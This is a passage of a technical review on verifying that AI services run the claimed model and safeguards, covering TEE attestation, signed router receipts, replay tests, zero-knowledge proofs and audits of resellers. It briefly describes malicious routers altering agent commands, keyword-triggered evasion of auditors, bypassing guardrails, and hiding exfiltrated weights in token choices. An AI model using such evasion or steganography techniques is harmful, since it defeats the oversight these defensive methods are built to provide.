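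A verifier can link signed records that share a hash. If the output hash in a fine-tuning record matches the model hash in an answer's record, the answer came from a model fine-tuned on the dataset listed in the first record. Someone trustworthy still has to say what the dataset's hash stands for, because the hash alone doesn't show whether the data was good. The method also doesn't cover the largest models yet, since the prototype assumes that the weights fit in one GPU's memory, and the paper leaves training across several machines to future work.

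### Testing the deployed system again

A signed score applies to one set of weights, so an approved system needs a new test whenever it changes. *Towards a Secure Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Elahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes SFAIR, a tool that lets a regulator repeat its tests after deployment. The regulator keeps a copy of the system it approved, sends the same randomly chosen inputs to the copy and the deployed system, and compares the scores. It runs the tests at random times, so a provider can't easily switch back to the approved version just for a test. One TEE protects the regulator's testing software and its copy, and another protects a program that watches the deployed system for changes.

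The researchers tried it on an open-source system that finds faces in photographs and classifies them by gender. Each run used 100 images to test each of four properties: accuracy, fairness, speed and robustness to small changes in the image. Over 500 runs, the unchanged system and the regulator's copy both averaged 79.83 out of 100. They then retrained the deployed system on extra images without registering the change. Its average rose to 90.06, while the copy's was 79.72.

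The retrained system failed because it no longer matched the approved one, even though its score had improved. An integrity check should fail a changed system, but that doesn't mean the new version was worse. It may not have been much better either, because the extra training images came from the same public collection as the test images. Elahi and colleagues also had to switch off SFAIR's identity check for the experiment, because it would have stopped the test before it produced a score.

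The TEEs added little time here, raising the average run from 92.71 to 93.46 seconds. A large language model would be harder to verify because keeping and running a second copy is expensive, and the identity check relies on identical results, which hosted language models often fail to produce. Elahi and colleagues suggest comparing such a model's scores with a stored baseline instead, but acknowledge that this gives a provider more chance to guess the tests or replay old answers.

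### Proof that a safeguard ran

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use attestation to support the claim that an AI agent is running a safeguard. AI agents are programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as web search. A developer may advertise that its agent has a guardrail, a program that screens messages and actions to protect users. Users can't see whether the guardrail is running, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent for them to check.

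In their system, the TEE first loads and measures a public program that contains the guardrail. The developer's private agent then loads as data for that program, which controls all the agent's inputs and outputs. For each answer, the TEE signs the program's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the answer. The user can check both without seeing the agent.

Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on GPT-5.1. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the answer in another 100, and the check caught every change. Running in the TEE made the guardrails 28–30% slower and the agent's answers 25–38% slower. Signing added about a tenth of a second, and checking a signature took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because everything in the enclave has to stay in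 memory.

Jin and colleagues' results also show that unsafe content can carry a valid proof. The content guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe material in the test, so about 46 of every 100 unsafe items would get through with a genuine proof that the guardrail had examined them. About 41% of its alarms were false. They warn that their proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

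The guardrail has to be public so that users can check it, but this also lets a dishonest developer practise on it until a harmful answer gets through. If the public program has a security hole, the private agent might also run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to load only prompts, with no executable code.

Another gap in the experiment was that Llama Guard ran on an outside service, which the attested program contacted over the internet. The attestation fixed where the program sent the text but didn't cover the weights of the model that classified it, so every proof would still have been valid if the service had switched to a weaker model. A provider could avoid this by running the guard model in an attested machine too.

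Even leading developers' safeguards are imperfect. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes that testers could bypass the protections of every system they examined. The time they needed to find a general method of doing so rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. A signature showing only that a safeguard ran would look the same for both generations. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* uses 25 expert interviews to examine how well today's oversight would hold up as AI systems become more capable, and how it could weaken.

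### One request, two intermediaries

So far the user has dealt directly with the machine that runs the model, but many customers go through a reseller or a router, a service that forwards requests to one or more providers. The customer's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider and can read and change everything that passes through. Xie and colleagues describe how a malicious router could attack a programming agent by altering a command before the agent runs it, replacing the name of a software package with that of a malicious lookalike, or copying passwords from the traffic. The router could also be set to misbehave only when a certain keyword appears, so that an auditor who sends test requests finds nothing wrong.

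One remedy is to have every company on the route sign what it did. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes adding signed records to the ordinary format of requests and replies. A company that changes a request or reply on the way signs a receipt that gives the message's hash before and after the change and labels the kind of change.

Suppose the hospital sends a question to a gateway, the gateway forwards it to a reseller, and the reseller buys the answer from the provider. The hashes are again invented.

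1. The hospital's request has the hash a10c, and the gateway forwards it unchanged.
2. The reseller fills in a setting that the hospital left blank, which changes the hash to b22f. It signs a receipt for the change from a10c to b22f.
3. The provider streams back an answer in pieces. It signs a receipt stating that request b22f produced answer c3d4.
4. The reseller passes the pieces on. The gateway joins them into one reply with the hash e5f6, signs a receipt for the change from c3d4 to e5f6, and attaches all the receipts to a final signed record.

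The hospital's software hashes the request it sent and the reply it received. It then checks the signatures and follows the receipts from a10c to e5f6. An unsigned change breaks the chain at the place where it happened:

| Unsigned change | What the hospital's software finds |
|---|---|
| The gateway adds a hidden instruction to the request | The reseller's receipt starts from 5d0e instead of a10c |
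| The reseller sends the provider a different request from the one it signed for | The provider's receipt is for request 91c7 instead of b22f |
| The reseller rewrites the provider's answer | The gateway's receipt starts from 6b30 instead of c3d4 |
| Somebody alters the reply after the gateway signs it | The reply has the hash f08a instead of e5f6 |

Guan's software labels such failures, for example as "tampered" or "request_mismatch", and has separate labels for unsigned replies and replies that broke off early.

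The hospital also has to decide whose signatures to require. If it accepts the gateway's alone, the gateway can leave out the provider's receipt and sign an answer from any model. Receipts also don't show that a change was reasonable, because the hospital sees the hash b22f and a label such as "fill in defaults", but not the text the reseller sent. If the provider itself runs a cheaper model than the one it names, every receipt will still be valid. Guan states that AEX doesn't identify the weights, and suggests combining it with hardware attestation.

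The evidence for AEX comes from a prototype on one computer with a simulated provider. Checking the signatures took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds in five scenarios, each run 20 times. That suggests the cryptography takes little time, but the harder problem is probably getting the provider and every intermediary to adopt the scheme.

### Sealing the router instead

Xie and colleagues avoid that problem with AEGIS, a design that prevents the router from reading or changing the traffic. A small program inside a TEE handles requests and replies and forwards the text unchanged, while the router's operator still manages accounts and billing outside the TEE. The program's measured code contains the list of permitted providers, so the operator can't divert a request to a server of its own. The provider doesn't have to change anything.

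In Xie and colleagues' tests, all four kinds of attack succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. The relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, of which 3.7 came from having a relay at all. One-megabyte requests took an extra 52 milliseconds, and four-megabyte requests an extra 183. Xie and colleagues also used real services, which Guan did not, and all 100 requests to each of three providers succeeded.

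A sealed router also protects an agent that acts on an answer before it is complete, such as a programming agent that runs a command as soon as it arrives. With AEX, if an intermediary has changed the stream, the agent can't verify any of it until the final signature arrives, which may be too late. With AEGIS, every piece arrives over a connection that the customer's software has already checked.

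However, AEGIS covers only one intermediary. In the hospital's case, a sealed gateway would still hand readable text to the reseller, and the hospital would have no protection after that. Xie and colleagues propose that a sealed router could require attestation from the next one, but they haven't built this. The operator can also see the size and timing of the encrypted pieces, and they warn that an observer could use these to reconstruct some of the text. AEGIS doesn't suit a router that needs to change requests or replies, for example to remove patients' names. Such a router could make the changes inside a TEE, but outsiders would then have more code to examine. AEGIS has 1,236 lines, while the nearest comparable open-source gateway, which does transform its traffic, has 10,434 by the same counting method.

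### Which claims still need a test

Signatures can carry most of the weight for some of the five kinds of status claim and very little for others.

| Kind of claim | What a signature can support | What still depends on a test |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A model with this hash produced this answer | Little, if the relying party trusts the hardware and the reference value |
| Integrity | The measured settings and prompt match the approved ones, and each intermediary signed its changes | Whether the approved configuration works properly |
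| Safeguards | A named filter examined this message | How much harm the filter misses, and how easily people can get round it |
| Assessment | This model received this score on this test | Whether the test measures what users care about, and whether the model tried its best |
| Operating state | This machine answered a fresh challenge, or this reply arrived complete | Whether the answers are as good as usual |

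A status display could show both that a safeguard is running and how well it performed in testing. "Llama Guard 3 active" would be accurate for the agent that Jin and colleagues tested, but a user would learn much more from "Llama Guard 3 active; caught 54% of unsafe material in testing".

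## Checking the computation itself: replay and cryptographic proof

A relying party can check the computation itself instead of trusting the chip maker and the physical security of the chips. In a replay, the verifier runs a recorded question and answer through a trusted copy of the model to see whether that model would have given that answer. In a cryptographic proof, the provider does extra computation to produce evidence that anyone can check mathematically. Replay takes far less computation, but the verifier needs the model's weights, which many providers keep secret.

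### Why two honest runs differ

Honest runs differ because of rounding, which depends on the order of the additions. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, investigated what sets that order. The chip's wiring determines part of it. The matrix units of NVIDIA's A100, for example, add eight products at a time to a running total, and other chip generations group them differently. Software determines the rest by choosing a routine to suit the size of the calculation, which depends on the batch size (the number of requests the server handles together).

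None of this is random, so a verifier who knows the conditions can reproduce the numbers exactly. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, ran several models repeatedly. The results were identical to the last bit whenever five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format the provider uses
- the way the provider splits the model across chips
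- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

The exceptions were some models with integer-quantized weights, whose software let parallel processes add to one total in whatever order they finished. Of the five conditions, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU. In a test on part of Qwen3-4B, all 71 million values matched the GPU's. Providers can also make results depend less on the order of additions. Some serving software gives the same result at any batch size. An early version reduced throughput by about 20%, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports minimal overhead for the version behind its V4 model. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*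 (2026) replaces rounded fractions with whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order, and gets identical results on a CPU and a GPU.

With exact replay, a verifier can use rounding errors as evidence. If a provider secretly processed extra requests alongside the declared ones, the batch size would change, and often so would the last digits of the computed values. But exact replay also repeats the provider's mistakes. If a verifier had replayed Anthropic's answers in August 2025 using Anthropic's own software, the bug that dropped the most probable token would presumably have affected both runs, and they would have matched.

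### A score for one token

Providers often use a mixture of chips and software, so a verifier may need a test that tolerates small differences. Karvonen and colleagues designed one, Token-DiFR (token divergence from reference), which relies on the provider and the verifier sharing a random seed.

Common serving software, including vLLM, samples by drawing a separate random number gᵢ for every token in the vocabulary. It adds this noise to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total:

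zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly its assigned probability. The seed determines the noise, so a verifier with the same seed adds the same noise to each token, and any remaining difference must come from the logits.

Call the verifier's best token v and the token the provider claims c. The score is the gap between their totals:

δ = (ℓᵥ + T × gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T × g꜀)

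Suppose the provider's logits differ from the verifier's by small errors eᵥ and e꜀. The provider's run could have selected the claimed token only if e꜀ − eᵥ was at least δ. So δ is the smallest difference between these errors that could explain an honest provider's claim.

Here is the calculation for three tokens at temperature 1:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Score if the provider claims it |
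|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Second | 1.5 | 0.9 | **2.4** | 0 |
| Third | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 2.5 |

The verifier picks the second token. Without the seed, a verifier would see nothing odd about the first, which has the highest logit and a probability of about 56%. With the seed, the verifier can explain the first token only by assuming an error of 0.3. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, about 99.9% of tokens from honest runs scored 0.15 or less. An answer can contain hundreds of tokens, so one token at 0.3 is weak evidence, and the verifier averages the scores of many. It also caps very high scores so that a single odd token doesn't determine the result.

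The verifier already has the whole answer, so it can score all the tokens in one pass, which processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating them.

### How many tokens a verdict needs

Karvonen and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a batch of tokens from an altered system gets a higher score than a batch from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

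In the experiments, an honest provider and the verifier produced the same token over 98% of the time. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. The AUC averages over all possible thresholds, including some that would produce many false alarms. The scores in the table use only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%, on a scale where 0.5 still means chance. The table covers Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested.

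| What the provider changed | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored the weights at 4 bits | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored its memory of earlier tokens at 8 bits | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

Detecting small changes takes many tokens because a slightly altered model still picks the expected token more than 95% of the time. The verifier missed the temperature change because it had to accept honest runs on two different types of GPU, the A100 and the H200. One honest A100 run had an average score of about 0.02, the same as an H200 run with the 8-bit memory. When the provider and the verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change.

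Deciding which runs count as honest is partly a matter of judgement. Another program for running the model, from the company Hugging Face, produced gaps as large as those from the 8-bit memory, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. They say users have to decide whether such differences are acceptable. How a verifier combines the scores also affects what it detects. Averaging them hid a simulated bug that affected 1% of tokens, but looking only at the most extreme scores exposed it within 10,000 tokens.

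Sharing a seed makes the test harder to cheat. A simpler test, without a shared seed, measures how probable the answers are under the trusted model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by quantizing the model and then adjusting the temperature until the average probability looked right. Token-DiFR, which uses the shared seed, still detected the change.

### Sharing a fingerprint of the calculation

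A verifier can check a provider on much less text if the provider sends extra data. As a model processes each token, it produces thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. In Activation-DiFR, by the same researchers, the provider and verifier each multiply their activations by the same random matrix, which compresses them into a few numbers while roughly preserving distances. The provider sends its compressed numbers, and the verifier measures how far they are from its own. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999, or 0.985 under the 1% false-alarm limit.

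An earlier method, TOPLOC, sends the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer. To detect the 8-bit memory with an AUC of 0.999 under the same limit, TOPLOC needed 0.56 bytes per token on matching GPUs and Activation-DiFR needed 0.28. With an A100 provider and an H200 verifier, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token and Activation-DiFR needed 7.25. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) group such fingerprints with learned proxy tasks, which a method called SVIP uses, as low-overhead checks that give statistical guarantees.

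Fingerprints don't show how the provider chose the words. It could write an answer by any means, run the correct model over the finished text and send genuine fingerprints. Having to run the correct model removes most of the saving from using a cheap one, but it wouldn't stop someone who wanted to doctor the answer. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both DiFR tests where the stakes are high.

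### Checking a few answers to judge them all

Nobody has to replay every answer. Suppose a share p of a provider's answers is wrong, and the verifier replays n answers chosen at random. If every check is perfect, the chance of finding at least one wrong answer is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of answers are wrong, the probability that 300 checks catch at least one is P = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of answers hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the number checked, so 300 checks work about as well for a billion answers as for a million.

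| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% are wrong | Chance of detection if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

The provider must commit to its records, for example by sending a hash of each one, before it learns which answers the verifier will check. Otherwise it could wait for the selection and rerun only those questions on the right model.

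Assuming that every check is perfect is a strong assumption. If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate, 300 checks of an honest provider will produce at least one false alarm 95% of the time. A verifier using a statistical test therefore has to combine the results before accusing anyone, but with exact replay, a single mismatch is enough to start an investigation.

Sampling works for detecting systematic cheating, such as serving a cheaper model, because that affects many answers. It is nearly useless against rare, targeted changes. If a provider altered one answer in a million, 300 checks would miss it 99.97% of the time. A hospital worried about one patient's case would need a replay of the answer given in that case.

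The checks need only modest computing power. Cankaya considers checking 3,200 requests a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each, to a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. If 0.1% of records were false, that many exact checks would detect the problem with 96% probability. The raw arithmetic would occupy about three server processors, and imitating the GPU's rounding would probably raise that to at least thirty.

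### Who can hold the trusted copy

Anyone can get a copy of an openly published model and compare its answers with those a company serves. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always choose the token with the highest logit, so nobody had to share a seed. Groq's answers were close to the original model's, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest company could pass this kind of audit by using the right model only when the temperature is zero.

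Customers can't replay a closed model's answers. An outside auditor could hold a copy of the model under contract, but it would need expensive hardware and enough security to protect one of the provider's most valuable assets. A TEE could hold the copy, as in Schnabl and colleagues' audits, but then the verifier depends on the chip maker again.

The provider can replay its own answers to expose faults and help protect the weights, though this isn't independent verification. An attacker who controls a server could smuggle the weights out by hiding them in ordinary answers. If 16 different words would all look natural next, the choice of word can carry four bits of the stolen file. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) replay answers with the known seed, which usually leaves only one acceptable token and therefore no choice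 in which to hide data.

With Qwen3-30B-A3B, their detector reduced the share of information an attacker could steal to under 0.5%. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take over 200 days instead of about one. They give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a difference that would matter to a provider replaying much of its traffic. The replay runs on a separate, isolated server, so the provider doesn't have to share its weights with anyone.

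### A proof instead of a copy

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. Here the statement is that a certain model produces a given answer to a given question. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The verifier can then check the proof using only the commitment, the question and the answer, without having to trust anyone's chips.

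Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and every entry in the result is a long sum. Many proof systems check these sums with a method called sumcheck. Suppose a provider claims that four secret numbers, 3, 1, 4 and 2, add up to 10. They are the values of f(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y when x and y are each 0 or 1, and the provider has committed to f.

1. The provider adds the values for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, g(x) = 4 + 2x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 6 = 10.
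2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and calculates g(5) = 14.
3. The provider sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 8 − 2y. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 8 + 6 = 14. It picks another random number, say 3, and calculates h(3) = 2.
4. The provider uses its commitment to prove that f(5, 3) really is 2.

If the provider had claimed a total of 11, it would have had to send a false line in step 1. Two different lines cross at no more than one point, so the false line would almost certainly give the wrong value at the verifier's random number. The provider would then need another false line in step 3, and the check against the commitment in step 4 would reveal it. Real systems choose from so many numbers that a false total is practically certain to be caught. A sum of about a billion terms takes only 30 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms.

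For other operations, such as exponentials, the provider proves that every input-output pair it used is in a table of valid pairs. Systems that hide the weights also mask the messages, which would otherwise reveal a little about the secret numbers each time.

### What proofs cost now

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Proofs have since become much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The paper also describes FlashProve, a 2026 system from Anthropic that works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Xia and colleagues list a figure that the vendor Attestable published for Gemma 4 31B.

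| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 0.39 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 0.023 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | 0.019 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 | 0.009 seconds |

The comparison is rough, because the systems use different hardware and prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens but checks only the next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser rule. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short as a complete one. Sable checks every token, the sampling and the point where the reply stops.

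However, Sable doesn't hide the weights. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits open models, or closed models checked by an auditor the provider trusts. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are smaller, at about 18.8 megabytes per request. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 mebibytes and takes one processor core 19 seconds to check.

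Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. That would be expensive for every request, but one GPU could prove a sample of about 930 requests a day for around $60. If the verifier chose the sample at random and every proof passed, it could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the day's answers were wrong. At zkLLM's speed, one GPU would make 108 proofs a day, and the limit would be 2.7%.

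The provider also has to serve the version of the model that it can prove, because the proof is no evidence about a service that runs a different version. Sable works in whole numbers, and its version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the ordinary 16-bit model at only 86.3% of positions. The two versions may still be about equally useful, since Sable's versions of two other models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU.

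*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to remove this obstacle by proving the answers of closed models without changing how providers serve them. The proofs are also meant to cover hidden prompts and reasoning. Most results so far are for small models, and one proof for Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song has not yet completed the formal argument that this version keeps the secrets hidden.

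A lighter approach checks only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values and reveals those along one path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while generating a zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. The client checked the result in about 12 milliseconds. But the provider must also reveal the weights along the path, which makes the method less suitable for a closed model.

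### Workflows with several models and tools

Many AI products pass a question through several models, a search step and outside tools. The wording can vary so much between honest runs that a verifier has to compare meanings. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) tested this on a small artificial workflow. The operator commits to the input and output of each stage. The verifier later reruns a stage several times and accepts the recorded output if its median distance in meaning from the reruns is below a threshold.

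A distance threshold of 0.608 worked well on easy cases. It accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. But when Alimoğlu simulated an operator that invented confident, wrong answers to the right question, 27 of 29 of these answers passed a check with five reruns. One that reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles was only 0.115 away from the correct answer, because the distance mostly reflects a text's subject. More reruns didn't help, because they measured the distance more precisely but it was still well under the threshold.

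Alimoğlu then set each question's threshold at the average distance between its reruns plus one standard deviation. This rule is strict where honest answers barely vary. It caught 19 of the 29 inventions, though not the one about the battles. The best fixed threshold that accepted every honest answer caught 9, even though it was chosen after seeing the results. The new rule accepted all 15 honest answers with five reruns but rejected three of them with three reruns. Fifteen trials are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a rule that rejected 18% of honest answers would have about a 5% chance of accepting all fifteen.

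Outside tools limit replay further. A website may respond differently than it did in the original run, so the verifier has to reuse the recorded response. The verifier can check whether the later steps fit that response, but not whether the website ever sent it. Alimoğlu also had no trusted copy of the language model and reran the questions through Anthropic's service. If Anthropic changed the weights behind the model's name, an honest operator might fail the check.

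### Verification between rivals

Two governments that agree to restrict AI might each suspect the other of tampering with chips, so they could not rely on ordinary attestation. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, proposes a design for this case.

1. Simple devices on the cables into and out of a data centre hash the traffic. Only the hashes leave the building, and both governments keep them.
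2. The owner of the data centre stores the traffic and the conditions needed for exact replay.
3. Later, the other government picks some hashes at random, and the owner feeds the matching data into a sealed room on its own site.
4. At least three computers in the room replay the work. The owner trusts one, the other government trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
5. If the computers agree, a short result leaves the room. It may contain nothing more than the hashes that the other government asked about.

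The weights never leave the owner's site, so the other government gets a replay of the computation but no copy of the weights. Optical splitters let each side see what the other's devices send out. A splitter is little more than fused strands of glass, so inspectors can check it with a microscope, which they can't do reliably for a modern chip. The fast processors that do the replay don't have to be trusted. A small trusted computer gives them the input but withholds the claimed result, so a compromised processor can't copy it.

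Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya lists many open problems. The other government's computer handles the owner's secrets inside the room, so even a leak of a few bits could matter. That computer could leak one bit by reporting a false mismatch, and the two sides would have to agree on how many mismatches to tolerate. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a hardware fault or a software error. Inspectors would soon wreck the agreement if they treated every mismatch as cheating, but they wouldn't deter cheating if they excused them all.

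Cankaya's fallback is zero-knowledge proofs, which would make the sealed room unnecessary. The draft bases its estimates of the computation required on zkLLM, so with the 2026 systems this option would take considerably less than the draft suggests. But a proof would have to reproduce every rounding step of the original chips to match the hashed traffic exactly, and Cankaya describes this as an open problem.

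## Testing a system from outside by its answers

Attestation, signed receipts and cryptographic proofs all need the provider to cooperate. A customer can also test a service without the provider's help by sending it questions and studying the answers. These tests give probabilities instead of proof, but researchers have used them on dozens of commercial services.

### An audit of unofficial resellers

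Many customers reach a model through an API (application programming interface), the connection over which their software sends requests. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs", which resell closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places where the developers don't offer them. The reseller gives the customer credentials but doesn't document where it sends the requests.

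The researchers searched the published code of academic papers and found 17 of these services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. Four of the services had shut down by the time the study was written up.

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three popular services in depth. Each service sold the same eight models, so there were 24 endpoints, counting each model on each service as one. They used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap, which sends carefully chosen questions and measures how far the replies are from those of known models in a database. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. Three more matched the advertised model, but at an unusually large distance.

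The researchers measured LLMmap's error rates on six endpoints they set up themselves, three of them honest. The tool raised a false alarm in 3% of trials on the honest endpoints and missed 5% of the substitutions. With a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so false alarms are unlikely to explain all 11 failures.

Identifying the substitute is harder. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model "supports but does not prove backend identity". In their tests, the endpoints sold as GPT-5 at two services most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A model of that size should fall much further behind. LLMmap can only identify models in its database, so these endpoints may have been running a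 model it doesn't include.

A service can also pass a fingerprint test and still answer far less accurately than the official model. Google's official Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly on MedQA, a test based on the US medical licensing exam. At the three resellers, the same model averaged about 37%, although all three endpoints passed the fingerprint test. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers used the real model but saved money by disabling or sharply reducing its reasoning before each answer. A hospital that checked only the model's identity would have missed a fault that made the service unfit for medical use.

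Across the 24 endpoints, price had no detectable relation to the loss of accuracy. The researchers chose the three services partly for their popularity and don't extend these results to the other 14.

### Companies that host Kimi K2

A service can also perform badly because of an honest mistake. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and many companies host them. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares these hosts on tool calls, the structured messages a model produces to trigger actions in other software, such as a web search. Moonshot AI sent 4,000 requests to each host and compared the replies with those from its own service.

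Its first measure checks whether the host's model calls a tool on the same occasions as Moonshot's. If P is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's model also made, and R is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host's model also made, the score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The second measure is the share of tool calls in the correct format. The table gives some results from November 2025 for the K2-0905 version.

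| Host or software | Tool calls made | F1 score | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,274 | reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | at least 80% | 100% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | at least 80% | 76.00% |
| Together | 1,266 | at least 80% | 71.96% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.52% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.60% | 84.47% |

Because sampling is random, even Moonshot's own service averaged only 84% in repeated tests, and Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. Nebius scored far below that. Its figures imply that about 485 of its 644 tool calls coincided with Moonshot's, which makes P about 75% and R about 38%. The low R means that the model at Nebius usually failed to call a tool when Moonshot's did.

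The formatting errors are probably accidental. The open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang scored only 76% and 73%, close to the four commercial hosts that scored 72% or 73%. Moonshot advises hosts to update their software and add a component that forces the model's output into the required format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of debugging the same problem, recommends versions of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates, the files that format a conversation for the model.

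Moonshot has since released a broader set of tests that also covers images, long answers and programming. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes differences between Moonshot's own service and other hosts as "widespread" and traces many of the reported problems to wrong sampling settings. A full run of the tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

These comparisons help customers choose a host, but they don't show whether a low score comes from a different model, a bug or a bad setting. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K2 and so competes with the hosts it grades, which means it isn't an independent verifier. But anyone can rerun the tool-call test, because Moonshot has published the software and half of the requests.

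### Asking the model its name

The simplest test is to ask a model what it is. Cai and colleagues put each question 500 times to several open models and their quantized copies. The models could often name their family and developer, but their answers about size or numerical precision were right less than 5% of the time. Asking therefore doesn't reveal a switch to a smaller model in the same family or to a quantized copy, which are both obvious ways to save money.

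The provider also controls the system prompt, which can tell the model to use another name. When Cai and colleagues told three other models that they were Llama, the models usually identified themselves as Llama, although some occasionally contradicted the instruction.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Examining how a model writes is a better test than relying on what it says about itself. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. They then check whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source.

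To compare two answers, the test counts the positions where they have the same token or character. The distance between the two sets is

D = (average matches within the trusted set) + (average matches within the service's set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)

Suppose the trusted copy answers a prompt with "cold wet day" and "cold grey day", and the service answers with "warm dry day" and "warm grey day". The two trusted answers have the same word in two positions, and so do the service's two answers. Pairing each trusted answer with each service answer gives 1, 1, 1 and 2 matches, an average of 1.25. So D = 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5. If both sets came from the same model, D would be zero on average.

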